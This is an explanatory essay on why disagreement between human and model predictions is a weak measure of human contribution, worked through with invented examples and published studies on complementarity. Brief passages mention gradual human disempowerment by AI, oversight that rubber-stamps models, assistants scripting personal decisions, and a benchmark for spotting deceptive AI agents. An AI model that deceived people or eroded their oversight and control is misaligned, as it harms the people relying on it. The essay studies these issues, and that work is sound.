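# Disagreement between human and model predictions as a measure of human contribution

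## What is measured when a human and a model disagree?

In a hybrid decision system, a human judgement and a model prediction both feed into one decision, as when a loan officer reads a credit score before deciding or a radiologist works with image-reading software. The human and the model regularly come to different answers. The usual measures of disagreement give the same number whether the person differs from the model for good reasons, bad reasons or no reason at all. Many people still read disagreement as a sign that the human contributes something, because if the human always did what the model recommended, the model could do the job alone.

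Take a patient who arrives in an emergency department with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. A doctor has to decide whether to admit the patient or send them home. To help, there is the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which turns nine characteristics of the patient, among them pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin, into a number from 0 to 23. Guidelines treat patients who score 0 or 1 as safe to discharge. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, looked at 3,617 such patients at three hospitals in one US health system. The doctors admitted 86% of them, although only about 42% went on to need urgent treatment, die within 30 days, or return to hospital within 30 days of being sent home. By plain accuracy the doctors did badly: their decisions matched the outcome in 55% of cases, against 79% for a rule that admits everyone who scores above 7. (They were playing safe. They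 admitted 99% of the patients who turned out to need it, the rule only 73%.)

But the study found strong evidence that the doctors used information that the score lacks. A doctor can ask whether a patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely, but the score doesn't include them. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024), a later paper on the same hospital data, compared patients with identical scores. For most values of the score, the doctors' decisions still predicted which of those patients would do badly.

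### The terms

*Auditing for Human Expertise* offers a compact way to write down where a human prediction comes from:

Y = f(X, U) + ε₁

Ŷ = g(X, U) + ε₂

Here Y is the outcome, Ŷ is the human's prediction of it, X is the inputs that the human and the model both have, and U is whatever only the human has. U is private information if it bears on Y and the human uses it. Noise, written ε₂, is variation in a person's judgments that is unrelated to the outcome. As an example, Alur and colleagues cite a study of judges in Louisiana, who gave juveniles longer sentences after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost.

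They also give a stylised case in which the two are hard to tell apart from outside. Suppose the outcome is X + U plus some chance variation, and a model that has only X predicts X. One expert reduces each factor to its sign and adds them, so she predicts sign(X) + sign(U) plus noise. Another expert predicts sign(X) plus noise. Both disagree with the model nearly all the time and may well be less accurate than it, but only the expert who uses U has information to add to it. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) makes a similar division for language models, splitting changes in forecasting performance into systematic bias, information relevant to the outcome and nonsystematic noise. Improvements of similar overall size came from quite different mixtures of these.

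A judge is calibrated when stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, if a doctor is calibrated, 70% of the patients given a 70% risk of a bad outcome will have one. Two judges with the same information can still disagree if one is badly calibrated.

Independent, or autonomous, input is a judgement that the human did not take from any model. Interest in independence predates the current wave of AI. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) links it to research on the wisdom of crowds, in which independence is one of the conditions for a crowd to judge well. The paper also links it to evidence that social influence makes people's estimates less diverse and can make the group less accurate.

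Independence in this sense concerns where a judgement came from, but statisticians also use the word for a stronger property. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) start by assuming that, given the true outcome, the human's answer and the model's answer carry no information about each other. They connect this assumption with an idealised setting in which neither side sees the other's output, and they concede that many real deployments will not fit that setting. Hiding the model's output from the human does not guarantee the stronger property, because a doctor and a model that rely on the same misleading blood test can go wrong together without any contact.

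Last, complementarity: the combined decision is better than the human alone and better than the model alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the condition in terms of losses, that is, of the error that each party makes over a set of cases:

L(team) < min{ L(human), L(model) }

This definition compares decisions with true outcomes, so one can establish complementarity only once the outcomes are known. It is also relative, so an unskilled human and a poor model can satisfy it by performing slightly better together than either does alone, even if they still perform badly.

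### The basic indicators

A gap is any measured difference between human and model judgements on the same cases, and there are several ways to put a number on it. Let there be n cases. For case i, write aᵢ for the model's recommendation, hᵢ for the answer the human gives before seeing it, and fᵢ for the final decision. If both parties also state probabilities, write pᵢ for the human's and qᵢ for the model's. The simplest indicators are then:

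- disagreement rate = (number of cases with hᵢ ≠ aᵢ) / n
- override rate = (number of cases with fᵢ ≠ aᵢ) / n
- mean squared gap = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²
- Kullback–Leibler divergence, for a yes-or-no outcome: D(pᵢ‖qᵢ) = pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) ln((1 − pᵢ)/(1 − qᵢ)), averaged over the cases

In this invented example, a model gives each of six patients a probability of a bad outcome and recommends admission if it is above 0.5. The doctor writes down her own probability, sees the model's, and then decides whether to admit the patient.

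| Patient | Model q | Doctor p | Model recommends | Doctor's first answer | Final decision | Bad outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | admit | admit | admit | yes |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | admit | discharge | admit | yes |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | admit | discharge | discharge | no |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | discharge | admit | admit | no |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | discharge | discharge | discharge | no |
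| 6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | discharge | discharge | discharge | no |

The doctor's first answer differs from the model's for patients 2, 3 and 4, so the disagreement rate is 3/6, or 50%. She switches to the model's answer for patient 2 but keeps her own for patients 3 and 4, so the override rate is 2/6, or 33%. The squared differences between her probabilities and the model's are 0.01, 0.16, 0.25, 0.09, 0 and 0.04, with a mean of about 0.092. The mean Kullback–Leibler divergence is about 0.218.

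That last figure depends on whose probabilities come first in the formula. If the doctor and the model are swapped, the mean becomes 0.209. The difference is small here but grows when one side is very sure. If the doctor gives a probability of 0.5 and the model 0.99, the divergence is 1.61 with the doctor's probabilities first and 0.64 with the model's first. Kural, Gebeşçe and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Divergence for Human-AI Collaboration and Cognitive Trust*, explain that putting the human's probabilities first gives a large divergence where people spread their belief over several answers and the model is confident in one. Putting the model's first gives a large divergence where people are confident and the model is either unsure or favours another answer. For their main comparison they chose the Jensen–Shannon distance, a related measure that is symmetric and always finite. They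 wanted to predict whether people would want to work with a model and would trust it, so a small gap was the promising result in their study, whereas someone using the same kind of calculation to measure human contribution would treat a large gap as evidence of it.

Judged by the last column of the table, which none of the calculations used, the model was right about five of the six patients, the doctor's first answers about four, and the final decisions about five. The final decisions were more accurate than the doctor's first answers but no more accurate than the model, so there was no complementarity. Of the two overrides, one corrected a mistake by the model (patient 3) and one rejected a correct recommendation (patient 4). Campagner and colleagues call these corrective and detrimental overriding. If patient 4 had instead had a bad outcome, the model would have been right about four patients,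 the doctor's first answers about five, and the final decisions about all six, which is complementarity. All four indicators would have the same values in both cases.

### Three claims, four reviewers

People use the gap to support at least three claims: that the human differs from the model, that the human adds accurate information, and that the human reached the judgement independently. The gap is direct evidence for the first. An example in which four new reviewers assess the six patients shows how loosely the claims are connected.

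The guesser tosses a fair coin for each patient, without consulting a model or using any information about the patient. Whatever the model recommends, the toss has a 50% chance of differing from it, so the guesser's expected disagreement rate is 50%, the same as the doctor's.

The informed reviewer examines and questions each patient without seeing the model's output. Patient 3 tells her that long-standing kidney disease has kept one of his blood values high for years, a fact missing from the model's inputs. She correctly discharges him, and her decisions on the other five patients match the model's recommendations. She is right about all six, and her disagreement rate is 17%, a third of the guesser's.

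The copier and the like-minded reviewer both have a disagreement rate of zero. The copier reads the model's recommendation and signs it. The like-minded reviewer never sees the recommendation, but works from the same chart, weighs the entries much as the model does, and reaches the same six answers.

| Reviewer | Disagreement rate | Differs from the model | Adds accurate information | Judged independently |
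|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | 50% on average | yes | no | yes |
| Informed reviewer | 17% | yes | yes | yes |
| Copier | 0% | no | no | no |
| Like-minded reviewer | 0% | no | no | yes |

Ranking these people by how much they disagree with the model puts the guesser first and cannot separate the copier from the like-minded reviewer. Accuracy doesn't separate those two either, since both are right about the same five patients. Telling them apart would require a record of how they worked.

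A reviewer who pastes the chart into a chatbot and reports its answer may differ considerably from the hospital's model, which is the reference for comparison, and still give no independent input. A reviewer who starts from the model's number and adjusts it for what the patient has told her adds accurate information, even though her answer comes partly from the model. The disagreement rate can also miss information that a human adds. If the model gives a patient 0.55 and a well-informed doctor gives 0.95, both recommend admission, so the case doesn't count as a disagreement, although the doctor's probability is much more informative about how urgent the case is. Measures that compare probabilities would detect this difference. But if the human's probabilities match the model's in every case, they can add nothing to the model's.

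A like-minded reviewer contributes something only if she could have disagreed with the model. Suppose that she and the model are each right 80% of the time, that both outcomes are equally common, and that their mistakes are unrelated. When they agree, the chance that they are right rises to 94%, whereas it would stay at 80% if she had copied the model's answer. But they would also disagree on 32% of cases in the long run. If she keeps agreeing for hundreds of patients, she is almost certainly making the same mistakes as the model, and her agreement is correspondingly weaker evidence that the model is right, even if she judged each case honestly.

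Researchers can also study the second claim directly. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) examines whether the human's decisions and the AI's decisions each provide information that the other has not used. Answering that question requires data on outcomes, while measuring the gap between human and model predictions does not.

### Why people want an indicator

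The gap between human and model predictions is appealing largely because it can be measured without outcomes. It requires only the two sets of predictions, which are usually easy to get. Outcomes arrive late or never, and for a discharged patient or a rejected loan applicant there may be no clean outcome to observe.

Predicted disagreement between a human and a model can be used to choose what a human should judge, but in one study another selection rule worked better. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) used 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Language models scored ten aspects of each paper, such as originality and clarity, and a rule then chose a few aspects for human judgement, with the aim of predicting the paper's average reviewer score. The study's preferred rule favours an aspect when the model's scores leave much of the variation in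 human judgement unexplained and that unexplained variation helps to predict the final score. With two aspects per paper, choosing those with the largest predicted disagreement gave an average error 0.08 to 0.14 points higher than the preferred rule did. This is a large difference, because for one of the models, having all ten human judgements lowered the error by only about 0.2 points compared with using the model's scores alone.

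A model that marks every paper two points too high, but ranks the papers as people do, shows a large gap on every one. Subtracting the two points leaves no disagreement for a human to resolve. The test has weaknesses, because a language model extracted the human judgements from old reviews, and Tan and colleagues expect their absolute results to be optimistic. But the point about constant differences does not depend on the data.

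A second use is to audit oversight, which matters legally where the law requires a human to supervise an automated decision. A very low override rate could mean either that the supervisor is just copying the model or that a careful supervisor is working with a good model. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests checking for rubber-stamping more directly by sending overseers cases that they ought to flag and seeing whether they do. According to a reply to the post, this would catch many failures but would favour the ones people already expect. It also misses institutional causes, such as staff who notice a problem but keep quiet for fear of liability.

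The most ambitious use is to track how much influence people keep over institutions. Gradual disempowerment is the worry that humans could lose that influence step by step, without any sudden seizure of power, as AI takes over work that economies and governments now need people for. *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*, a follow-up by a co-author of the 2025 paper on the subject, calls for ways to measure the process. It lists several open problems: which features of the world are relevant indicators, how to approximate and forecast them, how to assemble a representative portfolio that allows for what is important but hard to measure, and how to act on the metrics without turning them into targets that people game. The list does not name any particular metric, including the gap between human and model predictions.

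Counting how much people use AI would not show whether they have lost control. The LessWrong post raises this objection to many of the proposals its author had seen. If everyone uses AI to write code, they may have lost control of something or they may simply be getting more done. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which describes itself as the first systematic large-scale study of disempowerment patterns in real conversations with AI assistants, examined the content of those conversations. Among other things, it found assistants writing complete scripts for value-laden personal decisions, which users then appeared to follow word for word. Measuring the prediction gap would miss most of this, because the users had recorded no prior judgement to compare with the assistant's.

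The follow-up post comes close to discussing hybrid decisions in one place, where it calls for benchmarks of how well people and AI systems perform together, to give developers a reason to build models that work well with humans. Such benchmarks would measure complementarity, but according to the post, tests with users in the loop are expensive to run.

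## When does disagreement make a better combined decision possible?

A hybrid decision system that picks either the human's answer or the model's on each case can achieve complementarity only through the cases where they disagree. The potential gain depends on how accurate each is, and how much of it the system achieves depends on whether anyone can tell which answer to follow in each case.

### Choosing between two answers

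For a yes-or-no question, every case belongs to one of four groups: both judges are right, only the human is right, only the model is right, or both are wrong. Let B, H and M be the shares of the first three groups. Then:

- human accuracy = B + H
- model accuracy = B + M
- disagreement rate = H + M

The last line holds because two judges who both get a yes-or-no question wrong have given the same wrong answer. Adding the three lines gives 2B + 2H + 2M, which is twice the share of cases on which at least one judge is right. So:

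share of cases with at least one judge right = (human accuracy + model accuracy + disagreement rate) / 2

This is a ceiling on the accuracy of any method that picks one of the two answers. Suppose the human is right 80% of the time and the model 90%. If the human errs on every case the model gets wrong, and on others too, they disagree on 10% of cases and the ceiling is 90%, which the model reaches alone. If they never err on the same case, they disagree on 30% and the ceiling is 100%. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 26% (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) and the ceiling is 98%. For fixed accuracies, each extra percentage point of disagreement raises the ceiling by half a point.

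In practice the accuracies are not fixed, and a judge can disagree with the model more often just by being less accurate. A judge who is no use to someone making the decision can therefore still have a high ceiling. For example, a coin flip is right half the time and disagrees with the model half the time, so its ceiling is 95%, which is higher than for the skilled human who repeats all the model's mistakes. A contrarian who always gives the opposite of the model's answer is right 10% of the time and disagrees every time, for a ceiling of 100%.

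To reach the ceiling, someone has to know which judge is right whenever they disagree. If the judges' errors are unrelated, they disagree on 26 of every 100 cases, and the model is right on 18 of these and the human on 8. Settling each disagreement with a coin toss gives an overall accuracy of 85%, the average of the two judges' accuracies, whatever the disagreement rate. Always siding with the model gives 90%. To beat that, the person choosing has to side with the right judge in more than 18 of the 26 disagreements, or about 69%. Someone who does so in 75% of disagreements would raise the combined accuracy to 91.5%, still well below the 98% ceiling.

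The formula fails when there are more than two possible answers, because the judges can then disagree and both be wrong. Suppose a doctor and a model each name the right diagnosis for 20% of a group of difficult patients, never for the same patient, and give different wrong diagnoses for everyone else. They disagree about every patient, so the formula gives (20 + 20 + 100) / 2 = 70%, but at least one of them is right for only 40%. Subtracting half the share of cases on which they give different wrong answers corrects the result, but nobody can work out that share without knowing the outcomes.

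### Averaging two forecasts

With numerical forecasts there is an alternative to picking, which is to take the average. Write eₕ for the human's error (forecast minus outcome) and eₘ for the model's. The error of the average forecast is (eₕ + eₘ)/2, and expanding the square gives:

((eₕ + eₘ)/2)² = (eₕ² + eₘ²)/2 − (eₕ − eₘ)²/4

The outcome cancels out of eₕ − eₘ, so this difference is the gap between the two forecasts. The squared error of the average therefore equals the mean of the two squared errors minus a quarter of the squared gap. For example, if the outcome is 10, the human predicts 14 and the model predicts 8, the squared errors are 16 and 4, with a mean of 10. The gap is 6, and a quarter of its square is 9. The average forecast is 11, and its squared error is 1, which equals 10 − 9.

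The identity holds on every case, so it also holds for averages over many cases, and nobody has to know which judge is right. But it is a weaker argument for treating the gap as a contribution than it looks, because it compares the average forecast's squared error with the mean of the two judges' squared errors. An organisation that already has an accurate model wants to know whether averaging would beat that model. Averaging beats the more accurate judge only if the mean squared gap is more than twice the difference between the judges' mean squared errors.

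The doctor and model from the earlier example of six patients narrowly meet this condition. Counting a bad outcome as 1 and a good one as 0, the doctor's probabilities have a mean squared error of 0.155 and the model's 0.113. The mean squared gap between their probabilities is 0.092, so the average of the two has an error of 0.111, slightly better than the model's. If patient 4 had instead had a bad outcome, the error would have been 0.122 for the doctor, 0.180 for the model and 0.128 for the average. Averaging would then have been worse than relying on the doctor, even though the gap would have been the same.

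### The best weights

A simple average gives both judges the same say, which is a poor choice if one is much more accurate. J. M. Bates and Clive Granger worked out the best weights in 1969. Suppose that both judges are unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero. Let σₕ and σₘ be the spreads (standard deviations) of the human's and the model's errors, and let ρ be the error correlation, which is positive when the two tend to err in the same direction. If the human gets weight w and the model 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is:

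w²σₕ² + (1 − w)²σₘ² + 2w(1 − w)ρσₕσₘ

The value of w that makes this smallest is:

w = (σₘ² − ρσₕσₘ) / (σₕ² + σₘ² − 2ρσₕσₘ)

If the human is less accurate than the model, the human's weight in the best combined forecast is positive only if the error correlation ρ is less than σₘ/σₕ, the ratio of the model's error spread to the human's. For example, if the human's errors are twice as spread out as the model's, the human's weight is positive when ρ is below 0.5 and zero when ρ is exactly 0.5.

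The denominator of the formula is the mean squared gap. With the best weights, the share of the model's error variance that the human can remove is:

(σₘ − ρσₕ)² / mean squared gap

The gap is in the denominator of the fraction. The numerator reflects how closely the difference between the two forecasts tracks the model's error. A human helps when she tends to depart from the model where it is wrong, and in the direction of the truth. Departures unrelated to the model's mistakes only widen the gap.

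This is easy to see with some numbers. In each row below, the model's error spread is 1.

| Human's error spread | Error correlation | Mean squared gap | Best weight on the human | Best possible reduction in error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5 | 7 | 0.29 | 57% |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 0.20 | 20% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.8 | −0.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 0 | 17 | 0.06 | 6% |

In both the second and last rows, the human's errors are unrelated to the model's, but the human's spread doubles from 2 to 4. The mean squared gap more than triples, from 5 to 17, while the largest possible gain from using the human's forecasts falls from 20% to about 6%. Ranking the two people by their distance from the model would therefore put the less useful one far ahead. A simple average of the model's forecasts and either person's would be worse than the model alone, with an error variance of 1.25 for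 the first person and 4.25 for the second, compared with 1 for the model.

In the first three rows, a larger gap does go with a larger gain, which makes the gap a tempting indicator. The human's spread stays at 2 in these rows, so the gap can grow only if the error correlation falls. The fourth row breaks the pattern. At a correlation of 0.8, the human makes the same mistakes as the model, but larger, so the best weight on her forecast is negative. If she forecasts 3 above the model, the best combined forecast is 1 below the model. The gap of 1.8 in this row allows the same gain as the gap of 5 in the second row, provided that someone has enough past outcomes to estimate the negative weight.

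### Potential and realised gains

*Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) separates what a human and a model could gain together from what they do gain. The potential gain, called complementarity potential, is the total loss of whichever party is better overall, and it has two parts. The inherent part is the loss the team would avoid by following the better of the two answers on each case. The collaborative part is the remaining loss, which the team can reduce only by reaching answers that neither party gave.

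Their example has 25 cases. The AI gets 13 wrong and the human gets 15 wrong, including 5 that both get wrong. The potential is 13, of which 8 is inherent (the human is right and the AI wrong) and 5 is collaborative (both are wrong). The team makes 9 mistakes, so it realises 4 of the 13. It gets 3 of the 8 cases right that only the human had right, and 3 of the 5 that both had wrong, but it also gets 2 cases wrong that the AI alone would have got right.

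For yes-or-no questions, the inherent potential is the ceiling minus the accuracy of the better judge. It therefore shares the ceiling's weakness, since it can be large even when the other judge is a coin flip. The total potential counts every error of the better judge as avoidable, but some outcomes depend on chance events after the decision that no human or model could have foreseen.

The collaborative part is important because a team can gain even on cases where the human and the model agree. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rare disease for which neither the doctor's evidence nor the AI's is strong enough alone to justify treatment. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2% of patients have the disease and that, for one patient, the doctor's bedside observations and the model's analysis of past records each multiply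 the odds by ten. The doctor and the model each arrive at a probability of 17% and answer "no". If the two pieces of evidence are independent, together they raise the probability to 67%, which changes the answer to "yes". The disagreement rate would count this patient as an agreement. The ceiling formula doesn't cover the case either, because the team is pooling evidence rather than choosing between answers.

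Hemmer and colleagues trace complementarity to two sources: the parties have different information, or different abilities to process the same information. They tested the first with house prices. An AI estimated prices from tabular data, and people saw its estimates along with a photograph of each house. A second experiment used image classification and varied how far the AI's abilities differed from people's. They report that both sources increased the inherent potential and the realised gain, and that the teams outperformed both humans and AI working alone. So complementarity is achievable, at least when experimenters give the two parties different information or abilities.

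### Why stated confidence is not enough

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that settling a disagreement by following the human or the model, whichever is more confident, can make decisions worse, even when both are calibrated.

"A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration" considers two or more calibrated judges who give probabilities for a yes-or-no outcome, and any fixed rule that turns those probabilities into a single answer. A rule is reliable if it is always at least as accurate as the least accurate judge, in every possible setting. This is a much weaker requirement than complementarity, yet the paper shows that only rules that essentially always defer to the same judge meet it. Averaging the probabilities, majority voting and following the most confident judge each do worse than every individual judge in some settings.

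An invented example with fifteen patients shows how this can happen.

| Number of patients | Doctor's probability of illness | Model's probability of illness | Number actually ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90% | 90% | 9 |
| 1 | 90% | 40% | 0 |
| 1 | 40% | 90% | 0 |
| 4 | 40% | 40% | 2 |

The doctor gives ten patients a 90% chance of being ill, and nine of them are. She gives the other five a 40% chance, and two of them are ill. The model also gives ten patients 90% and five 40%, with the same results, but its ten are not exactly the same patients as hers. Both are therefore perfectly calibrated, and if each answers "ill" whenever the probability is above 50%, each is right about 12 of the 15. They disagree about two patients, and the more confident judge is wrong both times. Following the more confident judge therefore gets only 11 right. Averaging the probabilities also gets 11 right, because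 90% and 40% average to 65%, which still gives the answer "ill".

The doctor's 90% is accurate across all the patients to whom she gives it, but not among those to whom the model gives 40%. Calibration describes each judge separately, while the right way to combine them depends on how both predictions and the outcome vary together. Someone who had recorded enough of these cases would notice that patients tend to be healthy when the judges disagree. By answering "healthy" whenever they disagree, that person would get 13 right, the maximum possible.

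The general proof uses the same kind of construction. If a rule doesn't always defer to a particular judge, it must overrule that judge on some combination of probabilities. Peng and colleagues build a setting in which overruling the judge on that combination is a mistake. They do the same for every other judge, then join these settings into one in which the rule does worse than every judge.

The one exception is when a calibrated judge gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. The judge is then always right, so it is safe to let that judge overrule the other. A 95% probability would not guarantee this. Peng and colleagues suggest that one party could make the decisions while the other steps in only to correct obvious errors, as when automated systems make line calls in tennis.

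The theorem is about worst cases, so it doesn't imply that averaging or following the more confident judge usually fails. But someone who knows only that both judges are calibrated can't be sure that combining their predictions will help. Peng and colleagues point to two things that make combining judgements work elsewhere: independence between the judges, and data on how their predictions relate to outcomes. They put more hope in the data, because independence between a human and a model is hard to ensure.

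### When the model's quality is unknown

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask what a decision maker can safely do when such data are missing. In their model, the human knows how closely her own forecasts track the truth and how her forecasts and the AI's move together, but she doesn't know how closely the AI's forecasts track the truth. This situation is common. For example, a scientist can cheaply ask a language model to predict the results of hundreds of possible experiments, but running them to check the predictions is expensive.

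Someone who has measured the gap but not the outcomes is in roughly the same position. If two forecasts tend to rise and fall together, both may be following the truth or both may contain the same errors, and it's impossible to tell which from the forecasts alone.

Byun and Wilder use "complementarity" to mean an improvement over the human alone, which is a weaker standard than beating both the human and the AI. If the human knew all the relevant correlations, she could improve her forecasts whenever the AI's contained useful information that hers lacked. If she is uncertain about the AI's quality, she needs to make assumptions. Byun and Wilder prove that two are sufficient: the AI's forecasts have at least some minimum positive relation to the truth, and its errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with hers. She can then move her forecast a small step in the direction of the part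 of the AI's forecast that hers doesn't predict. This reduces her expected squared error for every level of AI quality she considers possible.

If the errors may be positively correlated, a guaranteed gain from a step in that direction is possible only when:

largest possible covariance of the two errors < (smallest possible covariance of the AI's forecast with the truth) × (share of the variance in the human's forecasts that is error)

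For example, suppose the AI's forecasts have a covariance of at least 0.4 with the truth. If error makes up half the variance in the human's forecasts, the covariance of the errors has to stay below 0.2. For an expert whose error makes up only 10% of the variance, the limit is 0.04. So a good forecaster can rely on an untested AI only if she is confident that its mistakes are very different from hers.

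Byun and Wilder then checked whether real errors look like this, using OpenAI's language models GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. On 43 social science survey experiments, human and AI errors in predicting effect sizes had a correlation of 0.22. On ForecastBench, a collection of forecasting questions with 7,383 human forecasts, the correlation was 0.96. They also tried several instructions intended to make the AI's errors less like people's. Only one of the twelve combinations of instruction and task, telling the AI to reason as a contrarian on the survey experiments, produced a negative correlation. With that instruction, the combined forecast had about 6% less error than the best forecast from the human judgements alone.

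The ForecastBench figure deserves some caution because the human forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.514, about twice what someone would get by answering 50% to every yes-or-no question. The contrarian instruction also more than halved the AI's error there. Forecasts this poor might be strongly correlated for reasons that have little to do with how people and models normally err. The result for the survey experiments is more believable, and it is less discouraging because the safe method reduced the error by nearly 3% even without special instructions, despite the positive correlation.

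### Shared evidence counted twice

The results so far concern an ideal decision maker. Amin and colleagues consider a person who receives the AI's recommendation and combines it badly with what she already knows. The effect of the advice is then the marginal value of the AI's information minus a behavioural penalty for using it imperfectly. The marginal value is the improvement a perfect reasoner could get by adding the AI's information to the human's own. Advice makes decisions worse when the penalty is larger than the marginal value.

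The mistake they study is correlation neglect, in which people treat two sources as independent when both rely on the same evidence. Suppose a blood test justifies an 80% probability of disease, or odds of 4 to 1. A doctor and a model each rely on this test alone, and both estimate 80%. The right conclusion is still 80%, but a doctor who treats the model as a second, independent opinion multiplies the odds to 16 to 1 and arrives at 94%. If an operation is worth the risk only above 90%, she will operate when she shouldn't.

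How much damage this does depends on information overlap, the fraction of the AI's information that is redundant given what the human knows. Amin and colleagues find three patterns as the AI becomes more capable:

- With low overlap, the AI's advice helps even people who neglect correlation. The human with advice is the best option at first, and the AI alone eventually overtakes her.
- With intermediate overlap, a weak AI makes the human's decisions worse, so it is better to withhold its advice. A stronger AI makes the advised human the best option for a while, until the AI alone is better.
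- With high overlap, the advised human is never the best option. The best choice switches directly from the human alone to the AI alone.

In this model the AI always wins in the end, but this depends on assuming that AI keeps improving while people never get better at using its advice. Amin and colleagues take the result as a reason to help people learn.

The gap between the human's and the model's predictions is an unreliable measure of how much their information overlaps. Two judges with the same information tend to give similar answers, so a small gap is a reason to suspect overlap. But if one of them is also noisy, the gap will be large even though the information is the same, and the person may still count that information twice.

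### Results across many experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest conventional review of the evidence. It covers 106 experiments from studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, with 370 measured effects, and compares combinations of humans and AI with whichever of the two did better alone. On average, the combinations did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

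This average includes both gains and losses. Combining humans with AI led to gains when the humans were better than the AI and to losses when the AI was better. One plausible explanation is that the human usually has the final say in these systems. People who are good at a task may also be good at spotting bad advice, whereas a person who is worse than the AI has to recognise the minority of disagreements in which her own answer is right. In the earlier example with accuracies of 80% and 90%, she would have to settle more than 69% of disagreements correctly to avoid making the system worse than the AI alone.

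The review covers little work on recent language models. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a newer review, uses AI agents to find studies, read them and extract the results, and is updated automatically as new research appears. Among experiments that also tested the AI alone, it still found that combinations performed worse than the better of human and AI, by 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18 for the difference). The agents work with minimal human involvement, so errors in how they read papers could affect the estimate.

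Disagreement could still have been useful in these experiments, despite both averages. A combination can fail because the human and the AI made the same mistakes, or because they made different mistakes and the human chose badly between them. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* provides some evidence for the second explanation. It reanalysed the 74 studies in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. Most of them did not use designs that help people learn, such as telling participants whether their decisions were right. Combinations did somewhat better in the studies that gave this feedback. Explanations of the AI's answers were associated with gains when participants also got feedback, and with losses when they didn't.

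This fits the theorem of Peng and colleagues well, since a person would learn from outcome feedback when to trust each judge. But the studies differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't establish that feedback caused the improvement, and the reanalysis recommends experiments that vary feedback directly. Combining judgements by formula, without asking the human to weigh advice, may also avoid some of the losses. analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports success with this approach in medical diagnosis.

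### A test on 1,886 questions

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) provides data detailed enough to show where the potential gain from combining human and AI answers is lost. Its 1,886 questions come from nine sources and cover specialist knowledge, fact-finding, reasoning, understanding long texts, and spotting deceptive behaviour by AI assistants. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and its most frequent answer counted as the AI's. Three to five people from a pool of 420 recruited online also answered each question, and their majority answer counted as the human one. Both the people and the model stated how confident they were.

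Xu and colleagues left out one set of 300 questions because the AI was already right on 98% of that set's test questions. They used 40% of the rest to calibrate the confidence scores and to choose rules for when to use the human answer. One rule used the human answer only if the AI's confidence was below one threshold and the humans' was above another. On the remaining 952 questions, the humans were right 49.9% of the time, the AI 68.9%, and the best rules 69.3%.

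That is a net gain of four questions, three of them about looking up facts and one from a set of difficult science questions. Xu and colleagues estimate that the study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect this small (its statistical power), so the result is compatible with no gain.

Part of the reason is that there was little to gain. The humans were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. If that share applies to the test questions, perfect selection would have given about 78% accuracy. Only the AI was right on about 28% of questions, so when exactly one side was right, it was the AI about three times out of four. A rule for choosing between them would have to be right more often than that to beat always using the AI's answer. The rules that Xu and colleagues tested kept the AI's answer on 93% to 99% of questions.

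The other difficulty was identifying which questions to hand over to the humans. On the 122 test questions where the AI was least confident, the humans answered 35.2% correctly and the AI 37.7%. Perfect selection between their answers would have reached 53.3%, a gain of 19 questions over the AI alone. The best threshold rule reached 41.8%, a gain of 5. So even where human answers could help most, rules based on the AI's and the humans' stated confidence achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain.

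A high ceiling can be misleading, as it was for SHADE-Arena, one of the deception tasks. Participants read records of an AI agent at work and said whether its behaviour was suspicious. The participants' majority answer was right on 42% of the test cases and the AI's on 58%, and the two disagreed on about 60%. Since this is a yes-or-no question, the ceiling formula applies and gives about 80%, which Xu and colleagues describe as a great opportunity for complementarity. But 71 of the 106 records did involve deception, so answering "suspicious" every time would have been right about two thirds of the time, more often than either the humans or the AI. Two judges this inaccurate will disagree a lot whether or not they know anything useful. The rules based on unassisted human answers gained nothing on this task.

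The AI's confidence also didn't help in the three deception tasks, because it was about as likely to be higher for a wrong answer as for a right one. Calibration can't fix this, because adjusting the confidence scores doesn't separate wrong answers from right ones.

Xu and colleagues also tried showing people the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. On the low-confidence questions, this raised individual participants' accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. Most of the improvement came from questions the AI had answered correctly, where human accuracy rose by 17 percentage points. Where the AI was wrong, human accuracy rose by 5 points, which could easily be chance, and participants still adopted the AI's suggestion 61% of the time. Agreeing with the AI more often when it is right adds little to a combined decision that already uses the AI's answer.

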